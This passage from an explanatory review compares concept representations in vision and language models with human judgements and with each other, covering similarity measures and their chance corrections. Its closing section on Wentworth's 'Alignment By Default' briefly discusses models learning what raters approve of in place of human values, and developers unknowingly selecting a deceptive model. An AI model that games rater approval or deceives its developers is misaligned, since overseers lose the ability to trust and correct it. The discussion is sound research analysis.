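The finding about broad similarity is hard to reconcile with Muttenthaler and colleagues' results. On THINGS, their supervised classifier agreed with people least and DINOv2 most. In Colin and colleagues' study, the base-size supervised model had the highest locating score and DINOv2 the lowest, so a correlation of 0.84 is possible only if the supervised model agreed with people more than DINOv2 did. The two teams may have used differently trained classifiers or taken representations from different layers. *Can neural networks model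 the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that convolutional networks matched human judgements best in their final layer, whereas transformers trained on images and text did so in their middle layers. The ranking of models by similarity to people may therefore depend on the layer used.

### Monkeys, children and brain scans

The people in these studies have language and schooling, which a model trained only on images lacks. Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, widened the comparison to macaques, American children and adults, and the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia. They tested more than 200 pretrained networks on three tasks of increasing abstraction: matching by a picture's meaning, by the regularity of a shape, and by a relation between items. As the tasks became more abstract, the choices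 of both the networks and the monkeys moved further from those of human adults. The networks' representations still shared some structure with every human group. Architecture, size, training method and the use of language all affected how closely a network matched people.

Another study of monkeys suggests that vision alone is enough to learn some categories but not others. Wang explains in *Visual Categorization* that monkeys learned to separate animate from inanimate things and could apply the rule to new pictures, but failed with categories that culture defines. They behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict roughly this result if "animal" is a useful summary for many kinds of mind and some other human categories depend on customs that photographs don't show.

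Animacy also stands out in recordings of brain activity. In *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, Kamitani (2026) used brain scans of five people looking at photographs to test whether brains and image networks respond in corresponding ways to the same change in a picture. For a change such as inanimate to animate, he estimated the change in brain activity, translated it into the network's terms, and compared it with the change estimated directly in the network. He then made the same comparison from network to brain. On a scale where 0 is perfect correspondence and 1 is chance, animacy scored 0.39, the best of the six properties in the main analysis, and the next best scored 0.52. Properties such as brightness corresponded best between early visual areas of the brain and early layers of the networks, while properties related to meaning did so between higher visual areas and deeper layers. The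 three networks were AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. DINOv2 was used only as one of three ways to define the changes, so the study doesn't show whether self-supervised training brings a network closer to the brain than training on labels does.

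## Comparing language models with human concepts

Language models have an advantage over vision models in matching human concepts, because their training text is already sorted into human words. People also mention cows, milk and barns in the same sentences, so even a record of which words occur near each other shows much about how people group things. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) found that word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) matched human categories about as well as modern language models did at their best. These two older methods give each word one fixed list of numbers.

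Agreement between a language model and people is therefore weak evidence that the world itself leads learners to human concepts. It can still show whether pretraining gives a model concepts that developers could use.

### From definition to word

Single words are awkward to test because a word like "bat" has several meanings. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to find the word that matched a description. Each prompt contained some example descriptions with their words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the answer is "moon". They used only base models, which have had no training after next-token prediction, so the results show what models learn from pretraining alone.

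Their main model, Llama 3 70B, produced the exact word for a description 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. Dictionary definitions are common online, so memorization may explain some of this. The researchers ruled out simple copying from the prompt by including the test description there with a wrong label, such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label, but as they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word.

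They then measured how similar the objects were to one another in the model's representations of their descriptions. The pattern of similarities after 120 examples correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after one example and at 0.97 with the pattern after 24. The model's arrangement of concepts was therefore fairly stable, whichever examples came first.

To see whether people arrange concepts in the same way, Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 3 with two simpler methods. FastText gives each word one vector, while sense vectors give each meaning of a word a separate vector.

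| Comparison with people | Llama 3 70B | FastText | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings for pairs of words (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Odd-one-out choices (chance is 33.3%) | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Sorting objects into human categories | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

The odd-one-out choices come from THINGS, where disagreement among people limits accuracy to 67.7%. Llama 3 covered 56% of the distance from chance to that limit and sense vectors covered 48%, so the large model's advantage on this test was modest. People had chosen between photographs, while Llama 3 had only text, and it did worst where people had relied on colour or texture.

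The model did better on specific properties. People had rated 52 combinations of category and property, such as the speed of animals or their size. The median correlation between the model's ratings and people's was 0.82.

The researchers also fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity from Llama 3's representations, using scans of three people looking at pictures of the objects. It predicted activity in many visual areas, especially those that respond to categories such as faces, bodies and places. A representation built from people's odd-one-out choices explained more of the activity in early visual areas. As with a linear probe, this shows that information related to brain activity can be decoded from Llama 3's representations, not that it dominates them.

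### Turning choices into dimensions

Odd-one-out choices can also reveal which properties people or models use to compare things. The method comes from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019). It gives each object $i$ a list $x_i$ of scores, none below zero and most of them at zero, and adjusts the scores until they predict the choices. The probability that objects $i$ and $j$ form the most similar pair, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

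$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink. A tomato scores (1, 0), milk and wine both score (1, 1), and a table scores (0, 0). When tomato and milk are compared alongside the table, they form the most similar pair with probability 58%. Replacing the table with wine lowers that probability to 21%, and milk and wine become the most likely pair at 58%. The third object changes which dimension matters, so a large set of choices can separate the dimensions.

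*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to about 4.7 million choices from each of two models. GPT-3.5 received the names and definitions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The researchers chose to keep 66 dimensions for each model because earlier work had found 66 for people, so the matching number is not a result of the study.

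| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions with a human counterpart | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Objects sorted into the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions per object that explain 95–99% of predictive performance | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

Dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport appeared in both models and in people. Only people had dimensions for white, red and black, or for tubular and spherical shapes. Only the models had dimensions for some narrower categories, such as headwear, livestock and frozen treats. People can recognize headwear too, but their choices didn't require a separate dimension for it.

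Du and colleagues counted a human dimension as the counterpart of a model dimension if their correlation was above 0.4. Two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variation, so some of the matches may be weak. Both models had also been through chat training, so the study can't show how much of the similarity came from pretraining. Much newer models have since replaced them.

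### The missing senses

The gaps in colour and shape also appear when models rate words directly. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of about 4,442 words by people and by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Some ratings were of general properties, such as how exciting a flower is. Others were of how much people experience a flower through a particular sense, or by moving a particular part of the body.

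For each property, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for general properties, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. Text apparently contains much less information about what people physically do with flowers, for example, than about how they feel about them. The models that had also learned from images agreed better with people on visual properties.

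### What later training adds

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open models to find which design choices predict agreement with people. They chose 128 objects from THINGS and asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "which is more like a lion, a banjo or a car?". From each model's answers, they built a 30-dimensional map of the objects. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled this map to fit one built from human choices, and measured the share of variation in the human map that it explained ($R^2$).

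Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of agreement with people. It was associated with an $R^2$ about 0.13 higher after adjusting for other factors. Larger models also agreed more with people (a correlation of 0.45), but size made no separate contribution once the analysis included factors such as layer width. Training on images had no effect by itself and a negative effect after these adjustments. This seems to conflict with Xu, Peng and colleagues' finding, but Studdiford and colleagues used words rather than photographs and had few models trained on images.

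Four models were available at several stages of training. Agreement generally rose when developers fine-tuned them on example answers and then on preferences between answers. A later stage of reinforcement learning made less difference.

The study leaves open whether human-like concepts come mostly from later training. The researchers built every map from answers to prompts, and a base model may do badly because it continues the prompt instead of answering it. The models' agreement with people also correlated at 0.68 with their scores on an instruction-following test. Xu, Zhang and colleagues read the internal representations of Llama 3 70B and showed that its concepts had a fairly human-like arrangement before any later training. Instruction tuning may rearrange a model's concepts, or it may mainly help the model express an arrangement it already has. Comparing internal representations before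 and after tuning would help separate these explanations.

### Compression and typical birds

Shani and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They used psychology studies from the 1970s in which people rated how typical items were of their categories, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers grouped the items by applying k-means, an algorithm that finds tight clusters, to representations from more than 40 models.

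The clusters matched human categories at about 0.55 in each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. The input-layer scores are harder to trust because the main text gives an average of about 0.45, while the detailed list in the appendix has no score above 0.3.

The models captured typicality poorly. If a model represents robins as more typical birds than penguins, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for word2vec.

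Shani and colleagues attributed the difference to compression. They scored each way of grouping $N$ items by

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c}_{\text{complexity}} + \beta\, \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} \|e_i - \bar e_c\|^2}_{\text{spread}}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of items in group $c$, $e_i$ is the model's representation of item $i$, $\bar e_c$ is the average of the group, and $\beta$ is a weight, which they set to 1. Complexity is the number of bits that the group reveals about which item it is. Spread is low when the members of each group lie close together. A lower total means a more efficient grouping.

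Suppose a model places robin at 0 on a line, sparrow at 1, penguin at 5 and salmon at 6, perhaps because texts about penguins and salmon both mention the sea.

| Grouping | Complexity | Spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow, penguin / salmon | 0.81 | 3.50 | 4.31 |
| Robin, sparrow / penguin, salmon | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The human categories in the top row score much worse. The models' clusters also scored better than human categories in the study by Shani and colleagues, who concluded that models compress aggressively while people keep richer, less efficient concepts.

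The example also shows why this comparison is unfair to people. Spread depends on distances in the model's own space, and k-means chooses groups that make it small, so almost any other grouping will score worse, even a sensible one. A better test would score human categories in a space based on human similarity judgements. Research on colour words has done something like this, and *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) describes its conclusion that people's colour names come close to the best possible tradeoff between simplicity and informativeness. Human concepts may therefore look inefficient only when efficiency is measured by a model's distances.

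The typicality result doesn't depend on k-means in the same way, but models' answers suggest that, when naming an example, they can favour the typical one far more strongly than people do. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of 105 models, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for a kind of tree, compared with 31% of people's first answers. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. Word frequency may contribute to this preference, as it did when models compared countries. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that models' word associations also varied less than those of 100 people at every randomness setting tested.

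Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through its training. Its agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly. So broad categories emerged early, as they did in the models trained on artificial languages.

### Answers and internal geometry

A model can answer like a person without its internal representations being arranged in a similar way. Du and colleagues tested this on two open models by comparing similarities based on the models' answers with similarities based on their internal representations.

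| Model | Answers and internals | Answers and people | Internals and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (text) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B (images and text) | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Llama's answers and internal representations agreed with people about equally well, although they only partly agreed with each other. Qwen2-VL's answers were much more human-like than its internal representations. However, those representations came only from the part of the model that processes images, so the rest of the model may have supplied the structure they lacked.

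The choice of internal representation can matter just as much. Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B definitions and examples in the prompt, and its representations predicted people's ratings of many properties well. Shani and colleagues gave the same model the bare sentence "This is a robin", and the layer that best separated categories had correlations with typicality between −0.11 and 0.05. The tests measure different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither test gives a single score for how human the model's concepts are.

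Agreement can also fall when researchers examine how answers relate to one another. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' judgements of individual sentences matched people's fairly well, but models and people agreed much less on which sentences were similar. An earlier paper, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), compared maps built from different tasks. A map based on a language model's comparisons of three objects at a time explained 82% of the variance in one based on people's lists of features. But language models' maps varied more from task to task than people's did. The models were from the GPT-3 era, so newer models may be more consistent.

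### New combinations

None of these comparisons shows that a model uses its human-like arrangement of concepts on new input. Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models don't necessarily use the representations measured in their study when generating ordinary text. A stronger test would be to remove a pattern from the training data and check whether a model trained on the rest extends what it has learned as people do.

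Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) ran such a test for grammar in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". In experiments with invented languages, people prefer to keep the adjective closer to the noun even when they have only seen one modifier at a time. The researchers searched 100 million tokens of Wikipedia for phrases with several of these modifiers and rewrote every one they found so that each noun had at most one modifier of this kind. They then trained models with 52 million to 350 million parameters on the edited text.

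The models still preferred the human-like order in 70% to 76% of test phrases, and on average gave it two to three times the probability of the reverse order. The strength of association between each modifier and its noun did not explain this preference. The models' preference was strongest for phrases like "these two dogs", while people's is usually strongest for phrases like "these fluffy dogs". Learning by prediction can therefore lead a model to extend a pattern in the same direction as people without direct examples, but the model may not weigh the evidence as people do.

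## Do separately trained models converge?

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that many kinds of learner will arrive at the same summaries of the world. If so, models that different teams trained on different data should represent things similarly. Researchers can test this by comparing the models with one another, without involving people. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that such convergence is already under way. In their view, networks approach a single statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever their training objective and whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which here correspond to images and text.

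### Counting shared neighbours

Two models usually have different numbers of internal dimensions, so researchers can't compare their representations number by number. They compare relations among inputs instead. Huh and colleagues found, for each input $i$, the set $N_k^A(i)$ of the $k$ inputs that model A represents as most similar to it, and did the same for model B. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap of the two sets:

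$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

One test compared a vision model with a language model using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model received the images, and the language model received the captions. The score is high if images that the vision model represents similarly have captions that the language model also represents similarly.

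Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of standard tasks also had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16, which means they shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 of the ten, since each neighbour would be shared with probability 10/1,023. The agreement is therefore far above chance but still far from complete, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

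The neighbour score depends on which features dominate. Multiplying the animal's number by 100 in the earlier table of four photographs keeps the same information, but comparing the two versions using one nearest neighbour would give a score of 0. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which changes affect only the description. Roeder and colleagues' theorem treats two models as equivalent if some invertible linear map connects them. The neighbour score is stricter because stretching a representation in one direction can change which examples are closest to each other.

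### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why separately trained models might converge. First, fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so training a model on more tasks leaves fewer options. Second, if some representation is best for a training objective, a large model is more likely to find it, whereas two small models may reach different approximations. Third, a large model could fit its data in many complicated ways, but networks tend towards simple solutions (simplicity bias), which narrows the options further.

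Simplicity bias is also the standard explanation for shortcuts. A shared preference for simple rules could make models agree, but it doesn't determine whether they agree on detecting the cow or the grass around it. Training on many tasks should discourage shortcuts that fail on any of them, but a shortcut that works on all of them would survive. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to general-purpose systems, because a specialised one may do best with shortcuts.

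They also give a mathematical example of a representation that models might converge on. They imagine a world of discrete events in which each image or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. A contrastive learner tries to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Under some conditions on the world, the best solution satisfies

$$f(a)^\top f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

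where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together and $c$ is a constant. The fraction depends only on the events, so a learner that sees images and one that reads text end up with the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of an image, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't hold in that case. They did find that colours which occur together in images, and colour words that occur together in text, both yield roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

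### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can appear more alike even when they have nothing in common. The problem mainly affects measures that compare all the inputs at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA lists the similarity of every pair of inputs in each model, subtracts averages, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

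$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B \rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}$$

Suppose two models assign $d$ random numbers to each of $n$ inputs. Any one number from model A has a small chance correlation with any one number from model B, whose square averages $1/(n-1)$. There are $d^2$ such pairs, and CKA in effect adds up their squares, so the chance agreement does not cancel out. For random representations of equal width, CKA comes to about $d/(n+d)$, which is close to $d/n$ when the width is small compared with the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, this gives:

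| Width of both models | CKA by chance | Overlap of ten neighbours by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Real representations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance levels are lower, but those levels still tend to rise with width. The neighbour score does not have this problem because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on width.

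Depth adds to the inflation caused by width. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 288 pairs, and comparing it with an 80-layer model gives 960. The more pairs there are, the higher the best one will score by luck. Gröger and colleagues showed that the inflation from searching $M$ pairs is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, so it grows slowly.

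To correct for both, they build a baseline from the models themselves:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $s$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same shuffle at every layer. Search all the layers again and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 200, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
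4. Replace the original score with

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 still means perfect agreement.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the 1,024 captioned images from the original study. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and corrected CKA showed no systematic rise with model size. The correlation for another global measure fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near one another, but not on the overall arrangement or even on the distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

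A correlation of 0.45 is still consistent with some global convergence. The correction can show that the evidence for a trend was weaker than it seemed, but not that there is no trend.

### Can the correction remove a real trend?

Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large pair scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the correction turns an increase into a decrease. The correction is fair if chance agreement produced the increase. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the threshold can rise for a reason other than chance agreement.

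They give an exact formula for the average CKA after shuffling, $\sqrt{r_A r_B}/(n-1)$, where $r$ is the effective number of dimensions along which a layer's representations vary and $n$ is the number of inputs. The chance level is about 0.10 for two layers with 100 effective dimensions each, and about 0.39 for two layers with 400 each. When researchers compare all layers to find the best match, the threshold depends on the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that matches best. One layer with many effective dimensions can therefore raise the threshold for the whole model.

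Shi and colleagues measured how CKA with vision models changed with model size in four families of language models. The table gives rank correlations between model size and the highest CKA score across all layers.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either the middle one or the last, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. The global trend may therefore have disappeared because they corrected a maximum over layers, and they consider global convergence an open question.

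Their evidence is also limited, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends rest on three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. Contrary to their prediction, the LLaMA-1 trend also reversed when they corrected each pair of layers before taking the maximum. Preprocessing mattered at least as much. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for shared neighbours when they clipped extreme values before normalising, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without clipping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. So the neighbour trend, which survived the shuffling correction, can still depend on whether extreme values are clipped.

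Greater width may also make models' representations really more similar. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests that representations are similar across models because they all encode which attributes each object has, roughly as a sum of one direction per attribute. A wider model can keep these directions closer to perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less with one another and the shared pattern is clearer in its representations.

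### What the models share

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, the researchers measured global structure without relying on exact distances. They linked all the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, which connects everything with the shortest total length of links, and counted the links two models shared. This overlap also rose with model size after the shuffling correction.

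They then required the models to agree on the length of each shared link or the distance between shared neighbours. A relation with lengths $d_A$ and $d_B$, after rescaling, received the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where a smaller $\tau$ is stricter (this $\tau$ is unrelated to the shuffling threshold). A 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost zero at $\tau = 0.01$. The neighbour score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value at these settings, and the tree score fell almost in parallel. Stricter weights have to lower the scores, but they also flattened the rise with model size. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

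The claim about global structure is weaker than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. The longer links, which connect groups of neighbours, overlapped more than expected by chance, but no trend with size has been established.

The local agreement is also rather coarse. With only 1,024 images to choose from, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be a lorry or a train. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched up to 15 million images and captions. At that scale, a vision model can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two models choose different but equally reasonable matches. The overlap between their ten nearest neighbours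 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, whereas pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable.

Shi and colleagues point out that overlap falls partly because using more images makes the test finer. But models that represent things alike can still pass a finer test. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, going from 256 to 16,384 images reduced the typical overlap between vision and language models from 0.091 to 0.0085, yet hardly changed the overlap between small language models that differed only in their random starting point.

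Koepke and colleagues also compared full similarity rankings on ImageNet. Agreement between vision and language models was highest, with a correlation of 0.75, when the researchers kept only the top three directions of each representation. It fell to 0.55 when they used all directions. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. The earlier trend of more capable language models agreeing more with vision models disappeared when the researchers measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but partly continued on tests closer to text prediction. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories such as vehicles and animals, but to arrange the members of each category differently.

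Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. This fits ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a word 100 times rarer would have about ten times the error. Agreement about common objects may therefore be weak evidence of agreement about concepts that are rare in the training data.

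### Untrained models that look alike

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612. The same architectures with random weights scored 0.864, so the untrained models were more alike than the trained ones. The overlap of five nearest neighbours was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

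The CKA figures are uncorrected, and with only 800 problems, network width probably inflates them. Width can't explain the neighbour scores, though, because chance overlap is only 5/799, about 0.6%. More likely, even a random network gives similar texts similar representations. Problems from one test share wording and layout, and networks with similar designs probably preserve these similarities in similar ways. High similarity between two language models therefore doesn't prove that they have learned the same concepts, or that they have learned anything.

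This result doesn't show that training generally drives models apart. The trained models' similarity was 0.875 in earlier layers and 0.274 in later ones. The later layers began at the first layer from which a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly. If the figure of 0.612 is an average over all layers, trained models may encode questions about as similarly as untrained models do, and then differ as they prepare their answers. The result also bears less on comparisons of images with captions, where the inputs to two untrained networks would share no wording or layout.

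Future studies could use both shuffled and untrained baselines. Shuffling breaks the link between the two models' inputs, so it shows how much similarity arises when the inputs are unrelated. Untrained models still receive linked inputs but have learned nothing, so they show how much similarity comes from the inputs and the architecture. A score that beats the shuffled baseline but not the untrained one is evidence of similar inputs rather than shared concepts.

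### Converging on the same shortcut

Models can agree with one another without sharing concepts with people, which is a problem for alignment researchers who want to infer shared concepts from agreement. Suppose two teams train models on different photographs of farms, and both models group images mainly by the colour of the ground. Each model will put a cow on grass next to a horse on grass rather than next to a cow on ground of another colour, so the neighbour score will be a perfect 1. A person who pairs the two cows would disagree with both models. The models agree because both datasets allow the same shortcut and it is easy to learn.

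In Michaelov and colleagues' study, language models converged on word frequency first, whatever their architecture. High similarity can also hide features on which models differ, as it did with the hard task in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

Even the ideal representation in Huh and colleagues' proof would not separate the cow from its surroundings. Suppose cows appear in 1% of scenes, grass in 20%, and both together in 0.8%. The similarity of "cow" and "grass" is then

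$$\log \frac{0.008}{0.01 \times 0.2} = \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

plus the constant, compared with 0 plus the constant for two unrelated things. Because the association is real, a better model of the world would retain it.

Usama and Chang's results support the objection more directly. Their models were more alike on the problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). The gap was clear for science and common misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for maths, where models that succeed may have fewer methods to choose from. If models agreed because they represented reality accurately, we would expect them to be most alike where they succeed. The results show that similarity is a poor sign of being right, although the models may fail for different reasons.

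A feature that both vision and language models represent is less likely to be a quirk of one data format, because the two kinds of model can't both rely on low-level cues such as pixel colours or word counts. But people chose what to photograph and what to write in the captions, so images and text can contain the same correlations, such as cows appearing with grass. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

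Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect the problem to an old one in the philosophy of mind. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog and also when they see a horse in poor light. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether the state represents "dog", "dog or horse" or a pattern of light. Finding the same state in a second brain wouldn't help, because that brain would respond to the same mixture. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends partly on its function, including how the rest of the system uses it.

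### Evidence that would close the gap

Showing that one model resembles people and that a second model resembles the first is not enough. If the similarities in one model have a correlation of 0.7 with people's judgements and 0.7 with a second model's similarities, the correlation between people and the second model could be as low as

$$0.7^2 - (1 - 0.7^2) = -0.02$$

With 0.9 in place of 0.7, the lowest possible value is 0.62. Researchers therefore have to compare each model with people directly, unless the models are very similar. *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a 2025 review, describes one such comparison. If brains share the supposed ideal representation, larger, more broadly trained and multimodal models should also match brain recordings better.

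The choice of inputs matters more than their number. If every cow in a collection of images stands on grass, researchers can't tell whether the grouping is based on the animal or the ground, however many people and models they test. They also need cows on sand and horses on grass. To test for a concept of honesty, they need false statements that most readers believe and true ones that most readers reject. If models and people still group these items in the same way, it becomes much less plausible that they share a shortcut.

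Researchers could run a similar test by varying the training data. They could train one model on photographs of cows on grass and another on photographs of cows on sand, then compare the two on cows in snow. If the models still agree with each other and with people, the background can't explain the agreement. Public models are less suitable because many learn from overlapping parts of the internet.

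Comparing a model with one known to use a shortcut also helps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that similarity measures show how networks are alike but not which parts of an image they use. Its method ranks image regions by their importance to the model under test and, separately, to a classifier trained to detect a sensitive attribute. If the rankings match, the model may be using that attribute as a shortcut.

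None of these comparisons shows whether a model uses the concept it shares with people. Usama and Chang trained a probe to read from one model whether its answer was correct. The probe was right 66% of the time on other models, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Yet deleting the directions the probe used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the problems tested.

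## What changing and reading trained models shows

A developer who wants an honest model needs the model's concept of honesty to guide what it does, not just to resemble people's. Researchers can train a model a little further and see which concept its new behaviour follows. They can also try to read a concept from the model's internal activity, then check whether the reading stays accurate on new inputs.

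### Alignment by default

The most hopeful view, which John Wentworth sets out in *Alignment By Default*, is that networks will probably learn a simple representation of human values from pretraining alone. A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, since it could predict everything the person does, but nobody could easily find the values inside it. Trees would be just as hard to find in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet networks trained only to predict often represent "tree" simply, with a single neuron or direction. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, and he gives a 70% chance that such networks will have a simple representation of human values too.

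Developers would then train the model further on examples of what people want. These examples would come from a process, such as raters judging answers, that is at best a proxy for people's values. Wentworth hopes the examples will be good enough to pick out the concept of human values, but too noisy for the model to work out how the raters decide. The model would then use its existing concept of human values to predict the raters' judgments. He puts the chance of this at 10–20% if the simple representation exists, and at about 10% overall. He warns that examples with the right amount of noise may not exist.

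Marty and colleagues' compression principle implies that the effect of noise in raters' verdicts depends on whether the noise follows a pattern. If the verdicts depart from the model's concept of human values on 5% of examples, a rule based on that concept needs about 0.29 extra bits per example to correct its errors. If the departures are random, no other rule can do better. But if they follow a pattern, such as favoring confident answers, a model can remove the errors by learning what raters approve of. If that pattern takes 2,000 bits to describe, learning it saves bits overall after about 7,000 examples.

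The pattern could take far fewer bits to describe, however, because the model has already been trained on many reviews and arguments and may have a concept of what readers approve of. If pretraining had cut the description to 20 bits, learning the pattern would save more bits than it takes to describe after only 70 examples. This is the weak step in the argument, because pretraining can make a nearby concept just as easy to select as the intended one, and the nearby concept may fit the examples better.

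Wentworth expects most training objectives to fail for this reason, although developers might find a good one by trial and error. His main worry about that approach is deception, which need not be intentional. If developers keep whichever model seems to do what they want, they may select one that only looks right.

### From insecure code to villains

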